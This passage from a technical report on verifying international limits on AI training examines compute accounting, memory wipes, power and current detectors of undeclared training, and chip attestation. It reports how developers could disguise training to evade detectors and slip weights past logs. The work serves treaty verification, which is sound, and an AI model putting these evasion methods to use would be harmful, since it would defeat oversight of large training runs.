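Annual figures matter because a developer can save a partly trained model and resume training the next quarter. A verifier that starts again from zero every 90 days would miss a run that stayed within the tolerance each quarter. For the same reason, the verifier should add up the remainders from all of a state's sites.

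The table also understates how precise the verifier must be. Training with 8-bit numbers would halve the percentages in the last two columns. Setting each check at half the treaty's limit, as Baker and colleagues suggest, would halve them again. For a state with a million chips, the verifier would then have to account for all but about 0.07 per cent of the chip-hours in a quarter. None of the three methods is close to that precise today. Compute accounting is therefore better suited to individual clusters, or to a treaty with a much higher limit, than to a low limit in a country with many AI chips.

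### Nuclear material accountancy

The IAEA has kept similar books for plutonium and uranium for decades. Its unit of concern is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. At the end of each period, the operator of a plant measures its stock and calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

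MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

In a plant that handles liquids and powders, the MUF is almost never zero, even if nobody has taken anything, because scales and chemical analyses have errors and some material stays in the pipes. Inspectors therefore combine the errors of all the measurements into a standard deviation, σ, and use it to judge whether the MUF is larger than measurement error would plausibly produce. If it is, they investigate.

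In a large nuclear plant, as in a large data centre, a small percentage error can hide a large loss. Inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, if the loss is about 3.3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the error in the material balance. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and σ is 1 per cent of that, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect from the annual balance is about 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. The IAEA compensates with more frequent balances, and with seals and cameras that can reveal a diversion even if the balance does not.

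The analogy does not hold for the closing stock. Inspectors can reweigh the plutonium still in a plant and compare the result with the books. Once a chip-hour has passed, nobody can count the operations performed in it, so the verifier can only compare one estimate with another.

The errors also have a different origin. A plant operator can falsify a sample but cannot change the mass of a kilogram, whereas a prover can choose how many operations its chips perform per hour or per joule. Independent measurement errors partly cancel when inspectors add up many items, but discrepancies that a prover creates on purpose can all be in the same direction. Finally, the significant quantity for plutonium depends on physics and hardly changes, while the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve.

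The IAEA's way of handling discrepancies is easier to adopt. Kimpson compares an alarm from a current monitor to an "anomaly" under nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but does not establish a violation. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of the kind used in arms control, and then check the suspicious site more intensively. The extra cost and intrusion would give provers a reason to keep careful records.

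### Idle chips and memory challenges

Data centres keep some chips in reserve, and a prover could declare chips idle while using them. The simplest safeguard is to switch reserve chips off under seal. If they have to remain ready for use, a power meter helps detect undeclared work, but idle power varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, one idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just run.

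Another test is the memory challenge. The verifier has the prover fill a chip's memory with random data, which cannot be compressed, and later asks for parts of the data at unpredictable moments. A correct answer within a short deadline is evidence that the data were still there. Because a chip needs memory to hold a model, it can do little training while its memory is full of random data.

The informal research note *notes on software based compute usage verification* estimates, from rough assumed speeds, that filling one H100's memory with data over the verifier's link would take about 17 minutes. It proposes instead sending a 100-bit seed, which the chip would expand with a function so slow that a cheat could not delete the data and regenerate them before the deadline. A cheat might still move the data to a disk, or have an ordinary processor answer the verifier's questions. The note,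 which warns that it probably contains major errors, leaves open whether the scheme would work on an H100. It also suggests a simpler arrangement, in which American and Chinese technicians jointly set up the chips in a data centre in Greenland.

Cankaya is more optimistic about detecting data that have moved. Reading a server's own memory takes about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has demonstrated a network probe that can tell the two apart. Cankaya's working paper also lists a forthcoming study, *Computational accounting*, in which an outside auditor fills all of a machine's memory and caches and then asks for the data at random positions under a deadline.

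In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried a method that lets other work continue. They gave a chip puzzles and timed its answers, which take longer when the chip is busy with something else. On an Nvidia T4, a small older chip, a language model with 7 billion parameters delayed the answers more than one with 1.1 billion. They also designed a test that keeps random data in the chip's own memory and checks whether the prover has moved the data to the host computer, since it would then have to return over a slower connection.

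Monfared and colleagues call these measurements heuristic indicators, not proofs. A slow answer suggests the chip was busy but doesn't show what it was running. The puzzles also use electricity and chip time, so frequent testing would reduce the capacity the verifier is trying to account for.

### Memory wipes

A memory wipe erases everything on a machine at one moment and then lets normal work resume. A secret run with no copy of its model elsewhere has to start again. On the 10,000-chip cluster, a 10 per cent remainder allows 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days but only 3 × 10²³ in a week. Weekly wipes could therefore stop a small remainder from building up into a large run. The verifier would also have to control what the prover loads back, or the secret model could return with the declared ones.

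Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of such a procedure by an engineering company that works on AI verification. The verifier sends a seed, and the machine fills its memory with hashes, each calculated from earlier ones. The verifier then asks for hashes at random positions. A prover that kept other data in place of some hashes would have to recalculate them before the deadline. The procedure is secure if

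q < γ

where q is the number of hashes the machine can calculate before the deadline and γ is the smallest number it needs to replace a missing one. The main processor in the tests calculated 40.9 million hashes a second, so a deadline of one millisecond gives a q of 40,900. Amodo Design set γ at 65,536.

Many of the hashes serve only as intermediate steps. With a single chain of dependencies, filling 130 gibibytes (GiB) would have required more than 2,000 times as many hashes as the memory could hold and taken about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller blocks made this much faster. The company estimates, by scaling up its results, that wiping the working memory of one compute tray in Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes.

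Disks are much slower. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 once its fast cache was full, so wiping a system with 15 terabytes could take more than a day. Weekly wipes would take up 0.4 per cent of the cluster's time if each lasted 43 minutes, and 14 per cent if each lasted 24 hours. The company is considering designs that keep storage outside the trays.

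The wipe must also cover every connected device at once, or the prover could move data from one to another. Some memory must still hold the operating system and drivers, and Amodo Design expects to reduce this to less than 1 GiB. But if each of the 1,250 eight-chip servers in the example kept 1 GiB, together they could store the weights of a model with more than 600 billion parameters at 16 bits each. The verifier would have to check that leftover memory by other means.

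### Breakdowns and non-AI work

Chip failures reduce an honest prover's usable capacity in two ways. Servers under repair do no work, which is fairly easy to show. A failure during training also usually stops the other chips, which go back to the last saved copy of the model and repeat the steps since then. At the failure rate Meta recorded, the example run would have about 125 failures if it used all 10,000 chips. If each failure set the cluster back 15 minutes, the run would lose about 310,000 chip-hours. The prover could account for these hours by recording the abandoned steps as well as the ones that contributed to the finished model.

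AI chips can also run physics simulations and other work unrelated to AI. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared work of this kind. This is correct behaviour, but the verifier must still find out what the work was. Baker and colleagues suggest several remedies. The prover could move the work to ordinary processors or do the same task with a neural network. The verifier could develop a special check for it, inspect the code, or look at the work directly if it isn't sensitive. Classified weapons simulations would be the hardest case, and the best solution is probably to keep them off registered AI chips.

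The table below shows a possible quarter at the example cluster, in millions of chip-hours. The prover is honest. Its inference service actually runs at 10 per cent utilisation, but the verifier assumes 12 per cent.

| Use | Actual | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 6.32 | 5.06 | 1.26 |
| Declared inference | 10.00 | 8.33 | 1.67 |
| Idle, confirmed | 3.31 | 3.31 | 0 |
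| Servers under repair | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Steps repeated after failures | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Non-AI work | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| **Total** | **21.60** | **16.86** | **4.74** |

The remainder is 22 per cent of the cluster's capacity, enough for 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training at 50 per cent MFU. If the verifier accepted records of the repeated steps and found a way to check the non-AI work, the remainder would fall to 2.93 million chip-hours, or 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still slightly more than half of a 10²⁵ limit. All of that comes from the gap between assumed and actual efficiency. For a cluster like this one, better efficiency estimates would do more than better meters to clear an honest prover.

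## Detecting undeclared training from power and current

Compute accounting works from totals, such as the energy a cluster uses in 90 days. A verifier can also study how power use changes from moment to moment, because large training runs have a regular rhythm that most other work lacks. Four studies from 2026 tested whether patterns in power or current could reveal undeclared training. The results are good for single chips and for a simulated building, but none of the studies used a real cluster of more than eight chips.

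### The rhythm of a training run

The chips in a training run alternate together between computing and exchanging results, and they draw much more power while computing. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) estimate in *EasyRider* that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 megawatts during computation and 7 during the exchange. Ko and Zhu (2025) modelled this cycle from published measurements in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. In their model, the cycle repeats about once a second, and computation takes 55 to 80 per cent of it.

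Copies of a model running inference have no common rhythm, because they serve different users and do not wait for each other. Each copy also keeps adding new requests to its batch and dropping finished ones, so its own steps vary. The fluctuations in power therefore partly cancel. The combined power swing of 100 chips is 100 times that of one chip if they rise and fall together, but only about ten times if they fluctuate independently.

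Grid operators have already seen the effect. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of measurements by Dominion, a utility in Virginia, that contained a data-centre rhythm of about 0.4 cycles per second. Engineers had first mistaken it for a grid stability problem. According to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), a run spread over several sites has the same rhythm at each of them. Matching rhythms at two distant data centres could therefore mean that both are training the same model.

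The rhythm can also be slower than once a second. Suppose 5,000 H100s train the 150-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, with 8 million tokens in each batch. At 40 per cent MFU, one step takes about 3.6 seconds, or 0.27 Hz. The largest dips in one power trace that Jensen and colleagues used were 22 seconds apart. A detector tuned only to rhythms near 1 Hz could miss runs like these.

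### Where to put the sensor

| Sensor | Access needed | Readings per second | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters built into the chip | Software on every server | About 1 | The chip's firmware and the software that passes on the readings |
| Current probe on the chip's supply cable | Physical access to every monitored server | 200,000 to 10 million in the 2026 studies | Its own probe and seals |
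| Meter on a rack | Physical access to every rack | At least 2 | Its own meter, and the wiring between meter and chips |
| Meter on the building's supply | A few points outside the computer halls | At least 2 | Its own meter, and everything between it and the chips |
| Grid recorder | None inside the site | Typically 30 or 60 | The utility that owns the recorder |

As with measuring total energy, the verifier must choose between many sensors near the chips, which pick up more detail, and a few less intrusive meters, which also measure everything else on site. Grid recorders are fast enough to detect a rhythm near 1 Hz and might help in searching for hidden sites. But Cheerla and Yogarathnam point out that a recorder at the edge of a site cannot always show why the site's load changed.

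The built-in counters are the easiest to read but also the easiest to falsify, because a prover that controls the server's software could invent readings or replay old ones. An outside probe avoids that problem, but someone has to install it, seal it and probably keep watch over it.

### Detectors built from examples of training

One way to build a detector is to record many examples of training and other work, then fit a classifier to tell them apart. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, using a coil clamped around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, which covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each in inference and in three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip.

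The classifier first separates AI work from other work, and then training from inference. It labelled 97 per cent of recordings correctly when tested on models that were not among its examples. Labelling everything as training would have been right 55 per cent of the time. The optimiser update, the part of each step in which the chip writes the new parameter values, made training especially easy to recognise. Memory speed probably limits the update, so the chip draws less current than during the calculations before and after it.

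The probe took 10 million samples a second, but the classifier was still about 95 per cent accurate when it used only one sample in 256, so a much cheaper probe might be good enough.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four different ways. They gave the classifier examples of three disguises and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the hardest. A further test, aimed at the optimiser update, raised that to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent in the four models for which they report the slowdown.

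All of this comes from one chip, and the inference examples covered only prefill, when a model reads a prompt, and not the generation of answers, which may matter a great deal. Kimpson applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to new recordings from an H200. The one fitted with examples of disguised training labelled all of the declared prefill as training. The one fitted without them mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of the prefill but missed all of one hidden training run. This was a hard test, because the workloads and signal processing differed between the studies. A verifier would face similar differences whenever it used a classifier from its own laboratory in someone else's data centre.

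*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses the chip's own counters instead. Nvidia's management software reports quantities such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speeds without revealing the model or its data. Rahman and Tajdari sampled nine of these quantities once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia processor, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their classifier, which used 30 seconds of readings at a time, was 98.2 per cent accurate. It detected 98.9 per cent of training and misclassified 3.06 per cent of other work as training. On undisguised work, it was more than 99 per cent accurate even for a type of processor left out of its training data.

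The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and refitting the classifier to detect them, producing 20 families of disguise. When they withheld one family at a time from the classifier's examples and tested it on that family, it detected 92 per cent of disguised training on average, but only 43 per cent for the hardest family. In the last round, the evader knew the classifier's internal workings, and some disguises escaped detection up to 94 per cent of the time. After refitting, the classifier detected 43 to 87 per cent of the disguises from that round that were new to it.

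Rahman and Tajdari describe that last round as a disaster scenario, in which a developer has stolen the classifier from the regulator. It could be the normal case between states, because a government is likely to insist on examining a monitoring device before letting it into its data centres.

Training on several chips was easier to catch, at 99.6 per cent or better for every disguise tested, because traffic between the chips adds further signs. This is encouraging, since a large run needs many chips, but the tests used at most eight chips in one server.

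All these figures also assume that the readings are genuine. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari checked the chip's reported power against a plug-in meter. The two readings rose and fell together during ordinary work. With some disguises, the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 for ordinary AI and scientific work. Only the plug-in meter recorded the extra power, so a verifier would benefit from having both kinds of reading.

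### Detectors built from the declared work

Alternatively, the verifier can record signatures of the declared work, as in the third accounting method, and flag anything else. It then needs no examples of training and does not have to guess how a prover might disguise it. Kimpson tested this approach with 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200 running a small model with 168 million parameters.

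The declared work consisted of prefill, answer generation and idling. Kimpson used recordings of these to fit a model that scores how unusual each five-second stretch of current is. Using a separate set of recordings, Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5 per cent of declared stretches exceeded. The monitor checked a new stretch every second and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches were over the threshold.

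On the test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes within declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 complete episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. In other recordings, which included five kinds of disguise, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches that contained training.

However, the margin was thin. The threshold was 0.629 on the unusualness scale, and the least conspicuous hidden run scored as low as 0.658. Kimpson's disguises did not include the kind that had worked best in the two classifier studies, and none of them adapted to the detector. A real inference service would also run several models under changing demand, and the verifier would have to record every kind of work.

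A classifier raises an alarm when work resembles training, whereas Kimpson's monitor raises one for any work that differs from what the prover declared. The monitor therefore suits a treaty that requires a full declaration. Under a treaty that restricts only training, it would raise many alarms about permitted work.

### When the reference recording is faulty

This kind of monitor depends on its reference, the recordings of declared work used to build it. If inspectors leave out one kind of declared work entirely, the monitor will go off almost constantly, as described earlier for idling, and they would soon notice the alarms.

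Other mistakes are harder to notice. Kimpson built one monitor from recordings of answer generation alone, but set its threshold using both answer generation and idling. The model had no examples of idling, so it gave idling high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. Training then scored below the threshold too, and the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so an outside observer would have seen no sign of a fault.

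Training in the reference has the same effect. The highest-scoring 5 per cent of the recordings fall above the threshold, so once training makes up about that share, the threshold rises into the range of training scores. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 stretches of training to 340 clean ones was enough to hide the least conspicuous run completely. Training can also get into the recordings that define normal work. When full fine-tuning made up 7 per cent of those, the monitor no longer flagged it at all.

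Inspectors can test a monitor by running known training on the chip and checking for an alarm. The working monitor flagged all of this training, while the one with the misplaced threshold flagged 0.17 per cent, so a single test would have exposed the misplaced threshold. But the monitor with 18 contaminated stretches would have passed, because it flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training even though it missed the inconspicuous run.

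The known training therefore has to be about as hard to detect as the training a cheat would run, so the verifier still has to anticipate disguises. Passing such a test also doesn't prove that the reference recordings are free of training. To know that, the verifier has to control the chip while making them.

### One meter for a whole building

A site with 10,000 chips would need up to 10,000 current probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham examined whether one meter on the building's supply could replace them. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated one, using Ko and Zhu's model of training and their own model of inference.

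Their detector looks for the rhythm of the training steps. That rhythm drifts, because all the chips wait for the slowest one, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. The detector divides a five-minute recording into overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it calculates how far each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz stands out from the typical level. It then picks one frequency per frame to form the path with the highest score:

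score = (total prominence along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) / number of frames

Training produces a strong path that moves slowly. Inference produces scattered peaks, and the penalty makes it costly to connect them.

With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of recordings, the detector found 96 to 100 per cent of undisguised runs, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98 per cent of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23 per cent of those with moderate drift. The meter needs only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cut detection to about a third.

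The simulation included eight types of disguise at 46 settings in total, and the detector found at least 95 per cent of runs at 43 of those settings. The best disguise hid 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detector caught 87 per cent of the runs that used it.

Disguising training also took a lot of extra compute. The best disguise needed 93 per cent more, which better tuning reduced to 81 per cent, and the second best needed 267 per cent more. These figures come from small experiments with a 30-million-parameter model and may differ for large models.

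These results depend on how realistic the simulation is. It may be pessimistic in one respect, because the simulated power falls by only about 30 per cent during each exchange, compared with 80 per cent in the estimate by Jensen and colleagues. The inference model has weaker support, because its authors have not checked it against measurements.

Some harmless loads also have a regular power rhythm. In a separate test, several detectors mistook a repetitive non-AI calculation, inference with regular bursts of requests, and a cycling power controller for training in at least 97 per cent of recordings. If a site may do small training runs or fine-tuning, the rhythm alone doesn't show whether a run is larger than declared.

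### Batteries that smooth the load

Large, fast swings in demand can damage generators, so utilities have begun to limit them. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, an American utility, allows a data centre's power to fluctuate by no more than 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. The job on 50,000 chips swings by 28 megawatts, so it would probably break that rule unless the operator smoothed its load.

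Jensen and colleagues built a prototype that combines a filter and a battery for each rack to smooth its draw from the grid. When the rack's power suddenly drops by 80 per cent, the draw from the grid falls gradually over 30 seconds or more. A building meter would then record little or no oscillation near 1 Hz, even though the operator had installed the equipment for a legitimate reason.

The verifier could put its meters between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If each rack has its own battery, the verifier would need one meter per rack, or about 140 meters for a site with 10,000 chips at 72 chips per rack. That is far fewer than one per chip, but the inspectors would have to enter the computer halls.

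### What the total energy can rule out

Since a rhythm reveals little about the size of a run, the same three researchers studied the total energy separately in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. Their worst-case figure for hidden work, 1.16 times an A100's capacity, comes from combining the limits on energy and chip time described earlier:

hidden work ≤ the smaller of (2.14 × h + 0.26) and 2 × (1 − h)

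Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, and hidden work is also measured as a share of that capacity.

The 2.14 comes from uncertainty about the declared work. A declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, while a hidden 8-bit operation used as little as 0.51. If the declared work runs at the low end, each of its operations uses 1.09 picojoules less than the high end, enough energy for 2.14 hidden operations. The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The second limit has a factor of 2 because the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. More declared work can hide more operations but leaves less time to run them. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16.

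The verifier could reduce the 1.16 to about 0.34 by re-executing the declared work on its own chips and measuring the energy per operation, but only if it also knew the clock speed of the prover's chips. Energy per operation depends on voltage, which changes with clock speed. Without the clock speed, the figure stays near 1. No method of checking it is ready for use, though an antenna beside the rack might detect it.

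Much of the remaining uncertainty is about idle power. Under the most restrictive assumptions, measuring idle power directly would lower the bound from 0.059 to 0.030. The formula does not cover a whole data centre.

### False alarms on thousands of chips

At a rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, or about 27,000 a day, which is more than any inspectorate could investigate.

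The false-alarm rate is also very uncertain. The chip in Kimpson's test was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one alarm came while it was idle. The remaining 0.475 hours of inference produced no false alarms, but a test that short is compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or 63,000 an hour across 10,000 busy chips. If the classifier by Rahman and Tajdari misclassified 3.06 per cent of other work as training, it would also wrongly flag about 300 of the 10,000 chips at any moment.

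The simplest remedy is to monitor fewer chips. If a hidden run used 500 of the 10,000 chips, a random sample of 100 would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent, chance of including at least one of them. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, the sample would produce about 11 an hour. But the prover must not know which chips are in the sample, or it could keep the hidden run off them. The verifier could fit the same sealed housing to every server and put working probes in only some of them.

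The verifier could also pool the results and respond only when many chips are in alarm at once. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips spends 0.1 per cent of its time in false alarm, the upper end of Kimpson's estimate for an idle chip. On average, ten would be in alarm at once. If false alarms on different chips are independent, a hundred at once would practically never happen by chance, whereas a hidden run on 5,000 chips should produce thousands. With a threshold of a hundred, a run on fewer than about 90 chips would go unnoticed, but a run that small is unlikely to matter under a treaty on large training runs.

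The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the chips' readings vary independently. A software update or a warm day could change the current on every chip in the building. On Kimpson's single H200, the same threshold flagged 0.1 per cent of idle stretches on one day and 9 per cent on the next. A change like that across the whole site would put about 900 chips over the threshold at once, and the pooled readings would look like a large hidden run.

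Repeated observation helps because a large run lasts much longer than a typical false alarm. At 40 per cent MFU, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy all 10,000 chips for about 70 hours if they were H100s. The verifier can therefore wait for evidence to accumulate and doesn't need to detect the run within three seconds.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* includes a method for doing this with a building meter. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, separate five-minute recordings would give about three false alarms a day. The method instead compares each recording with 5,000 simulated recordings of declared work, and calculates roughly what fraction of them, p, scored at least as high. It then multiplies together the values of

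1 / (2√p)

for all the recordings so far, and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A recording in the top 1 per cent multiplies the product by 5, so five of these in a row are enough. A typical recording, with p = 0.5, multiplies it by 0.71, so the effect of an isolated high score soon fades.

In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, this method raised three false alarms. Against the best disguise, it caught 44 per cent of runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. For 25 of the 200 disguised runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so watching for longer would not have helped.

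Repeating the recording also can't correct an error that is the same every time. If a power controller or a regular inference job has a rhythm like that of training, each new recording adds misleading evidence against the prover. The verifier could list the known rhythms at each site and ignore them, but then it might miss training at those frequencies.

Before relying on any of these methods, the verifier would have to measure the false-alarm rate at the site. If a test of t hours produces no false alarms, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/t per hour. To show that 10,000 separately monitored chips would together give no more than one false alarm a day, the verifier would need 720,000 chip-hours without an alarm. Testing all the chips at once would take three days, but the verifier would need some other way of knowing that none of them was secretly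 training a model during the test.

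## What a chip can attest about itself

Meters and current probes give only indirect evidence of what a chip is doing. The chip handles the code and data, so a record it signs could be far more precise. Many data-centre chips already support remote attestation, which cloud customers use to protect their secrets. Verifying a limit on training runs would require much more information than the chips now sign, and a rival state would have good reasons to doubt the signature.

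### Remote attestation step by step

1. During manufacture, the maker puts a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only the chip should be able to sign with the secret key, but anyone can check the signature with the public one.
2. When the chip starts, a small program in permanent memory calculates a hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
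3. Someone outside sends the chip a nonce, a random number for use only once.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurements and the nonce. The nonce stops the prover from reusing an old report, made when the chip was running approved software.
5. The recipient checks the signature, confirms that the maker has not revoked the certificate, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

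The order of measurement matters. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a guide to remote attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), gives the example of a device with a read-only start-up program, a bootloader and an operating system. The start-up program has to store the bootloader's measurement where the bootloader cannot change it, or a tampered bootloader could substitute the measurement of a genuine one. Nothing measures the start-up program itself, so the recipient has to trust the manufacturer's assurance that it is genuine.

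The IETF guide also names the parties involved. With Nvidia's AI chips, one company fills most of the roles.

| Role | Task | With Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The chip |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence | Nvidia, which certifies the chip's key |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | Nvidia |
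| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the approved measurements | Usually Nvidia's online service |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The customer |

The IETF's "verifier" is typically software that judges one device's report, which is a narrower job than judging whether a state has kept a treaty. A treaty verifier is closer to the IETF's "relying party", but it would also want to approve the reference values and compare the report against them itself.

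### What current chips can sign

Nvidia developed its attestation for confidential computing, so that customers can check a rented chip before sending it their data. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists some of the results, including the versions of the chip's firmware and of the driver (the software through which the host computer controls the chip), whether the nonce is correct, and whether the measurements match the approved values. In the H100's generation of chips, the driver passes on the request and a small processor inside the chip returns the signed measurements, according to a developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*.

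Nvidia signs and hosts the approved values, and states in its privacy notice that it collects users' IP addresses and each chip's unique identity. A Chinese data centre that used the online service would therefore give an American company a partial inventory of the chips it holds. Nvidia also supports checks on machines with no internet connection, which would avoid this.

Attestation now extends beyond single chips. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several of the company's network cards, and Google Cloud's documentation describes report formats for groups of Nvidia chips and the switches that connect them. Birkholz and colleagues call such a group a composite device, in which one member collects evidence from the others and sends it on. A cluster of 5,000 chips in eight-chip servers would still produce 625 sets of evidence, which would not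 show whether the servers had worked on the same model.

In China, Alibaba Cloud offers signed reports on a chip's hardware, firmware and status. Its description of the reports mentions NVLink, Nvidia's technology for connecting chips, so they appear to come from American-designed hardware. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the chip designers that have built or announced their own versions of confidential computing.

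A failed attestation check doesn't prove tampering. Nvidia warns that when technicians permanently switch off a faulty memory channel, the chip's measurements change and older drivers report a mismatch. Inspectors would need the repair records before accusing anyone of tampering.

### What a training rule needs

Two clusters with the same chips, drivers and firmware could return the same valid attestation even if one is training a small permitted model and the other is three weeks into a run that breaks the treaty. The attestation would show that the chips are genuine, run known system software and are in a protected mode. It would not identify the training code or data, count the operations or show what the chips did last week.

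The simplest improvement is to measure the workload as well. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) attributes one such approach to the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security. In it, the hardware keys sign a record of the software first loaded and a temporary key. The temporary key then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who receives the detailed logs can check them against the signatures. This supports claims about the work in the logs, but the developer could run other work on software that keeps no such records.

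Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates that would cover everything a chip runs. Before starting a job, the prover would declare whether it was training or inference and where in memory the model and data would be. System software that the prover could not replace would check the declaration and sign the result.

That check is difficult because a prover could disguise the weights of a forbidden model as ordinary output. The software can't assume that the file labelled "model" is the real one, so it would have to examine how data move during the run for signs such as the exchange of gradients. Baker and colleagues consider detecting disguised models and data an unsolved problem.

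The software must also stay in place after the chip starts. One safeguard is an irreversible counter that increases with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. The verifier could also request fresh attestations at random times.

### Counting operations across thousands of chips

A protected counter inside each chip would solve much of the accounting problem, because the verifier would no longer have to infer the number of operations from chip-hours or electricity use. But a cluster's combined count would not show how much computation went into a particular model. To determine that, the verifier would also need records that trace the data from chip to chip.

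Petrie and Aarne describe a way to count the operations behind a chip's output using an interlock, a device that all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through. The operators first switch each chip off and on to clear its memory, and its operation count starts at zero. Whenever a chip sends data, its interlock attaches a log with the operation count of every chip that could have influenced those data. The receiving chip's interlock adds any new chips to its own log and keeps the higher count for chips already listed.

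Logging each chip's operations in a separate entry prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips passed along only a running total, B would report 3,000 operations and A would add them to its own 2,000, making 5,000. With separate entries, the log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

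At about 28 bytes per chip, the log would take up 140 kilobytes for a 5,000-chip cluster and about 30 megabytes for a million chips. A full record of every operation would be much larger, about 230 terabytes for the 53-day example run, based on Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate of 10 kilobytes per chip per second.

The final log gives the hardware FLOP that could have contributed to the model. It may leave out failed attempts to generate synthetic data if the chip never sends them on. A treaty that counted those attempts, as the European Commission does, would need a separate entry for them.

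Data from outside the cluster are the main loophole. A developer could train a model to just under the limit, copy the weights out, and reload them as "data" with a count of zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect large inputs and record their hashes, or that the interlock accept only data whose hash is at least three months old. With this delay, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in runs of 10²⁶ would take about 30 months. Small inputs could enter without explanation if the log kept a running total of their size.

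### A certificate for one training run

The table illustrates what a certificate might contain for the example model, which has 150 billion parameters and is trained with full recomputation. No standard for such a certificate exists, and current chips could not supply most of the entries.

| Field | Illustrative entry | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 418 | A counter that can only increase |
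| Period | 1 March to 23 April 2028 | Protected clock |
| Chips | Hash of a list of 5,000 chip identities | Each chip's secret key |
| System software | Version number and hash | Measurements at start-up |
| Training code | Hash | Measurement when loaded |
| Training data | Hash; 10 trillion tokens | Log of incoming data |
| Starting weights | Hash; random values | Record of the first state |
| Final weights | Hash | Record of the last state |
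| Operations | 1.2 × 10²⁵ hardware FLOP, 16-bit | Protected counters and linked logs |
| Chip time | 6.3 million chip-hours | Protected clock |
| Other models used | None | Log of incoming data |
| Unexplained incoming data | 2 gigabytes | Log of incoming data |
| Challenge and signatures | Verifier's nonce; signatures from all 5,000 chips | Chips' secret keys |

The 2-gigabyte allowance for unexplained data is far too small to bring in a finished model of this size, whose weights would fill about 300 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

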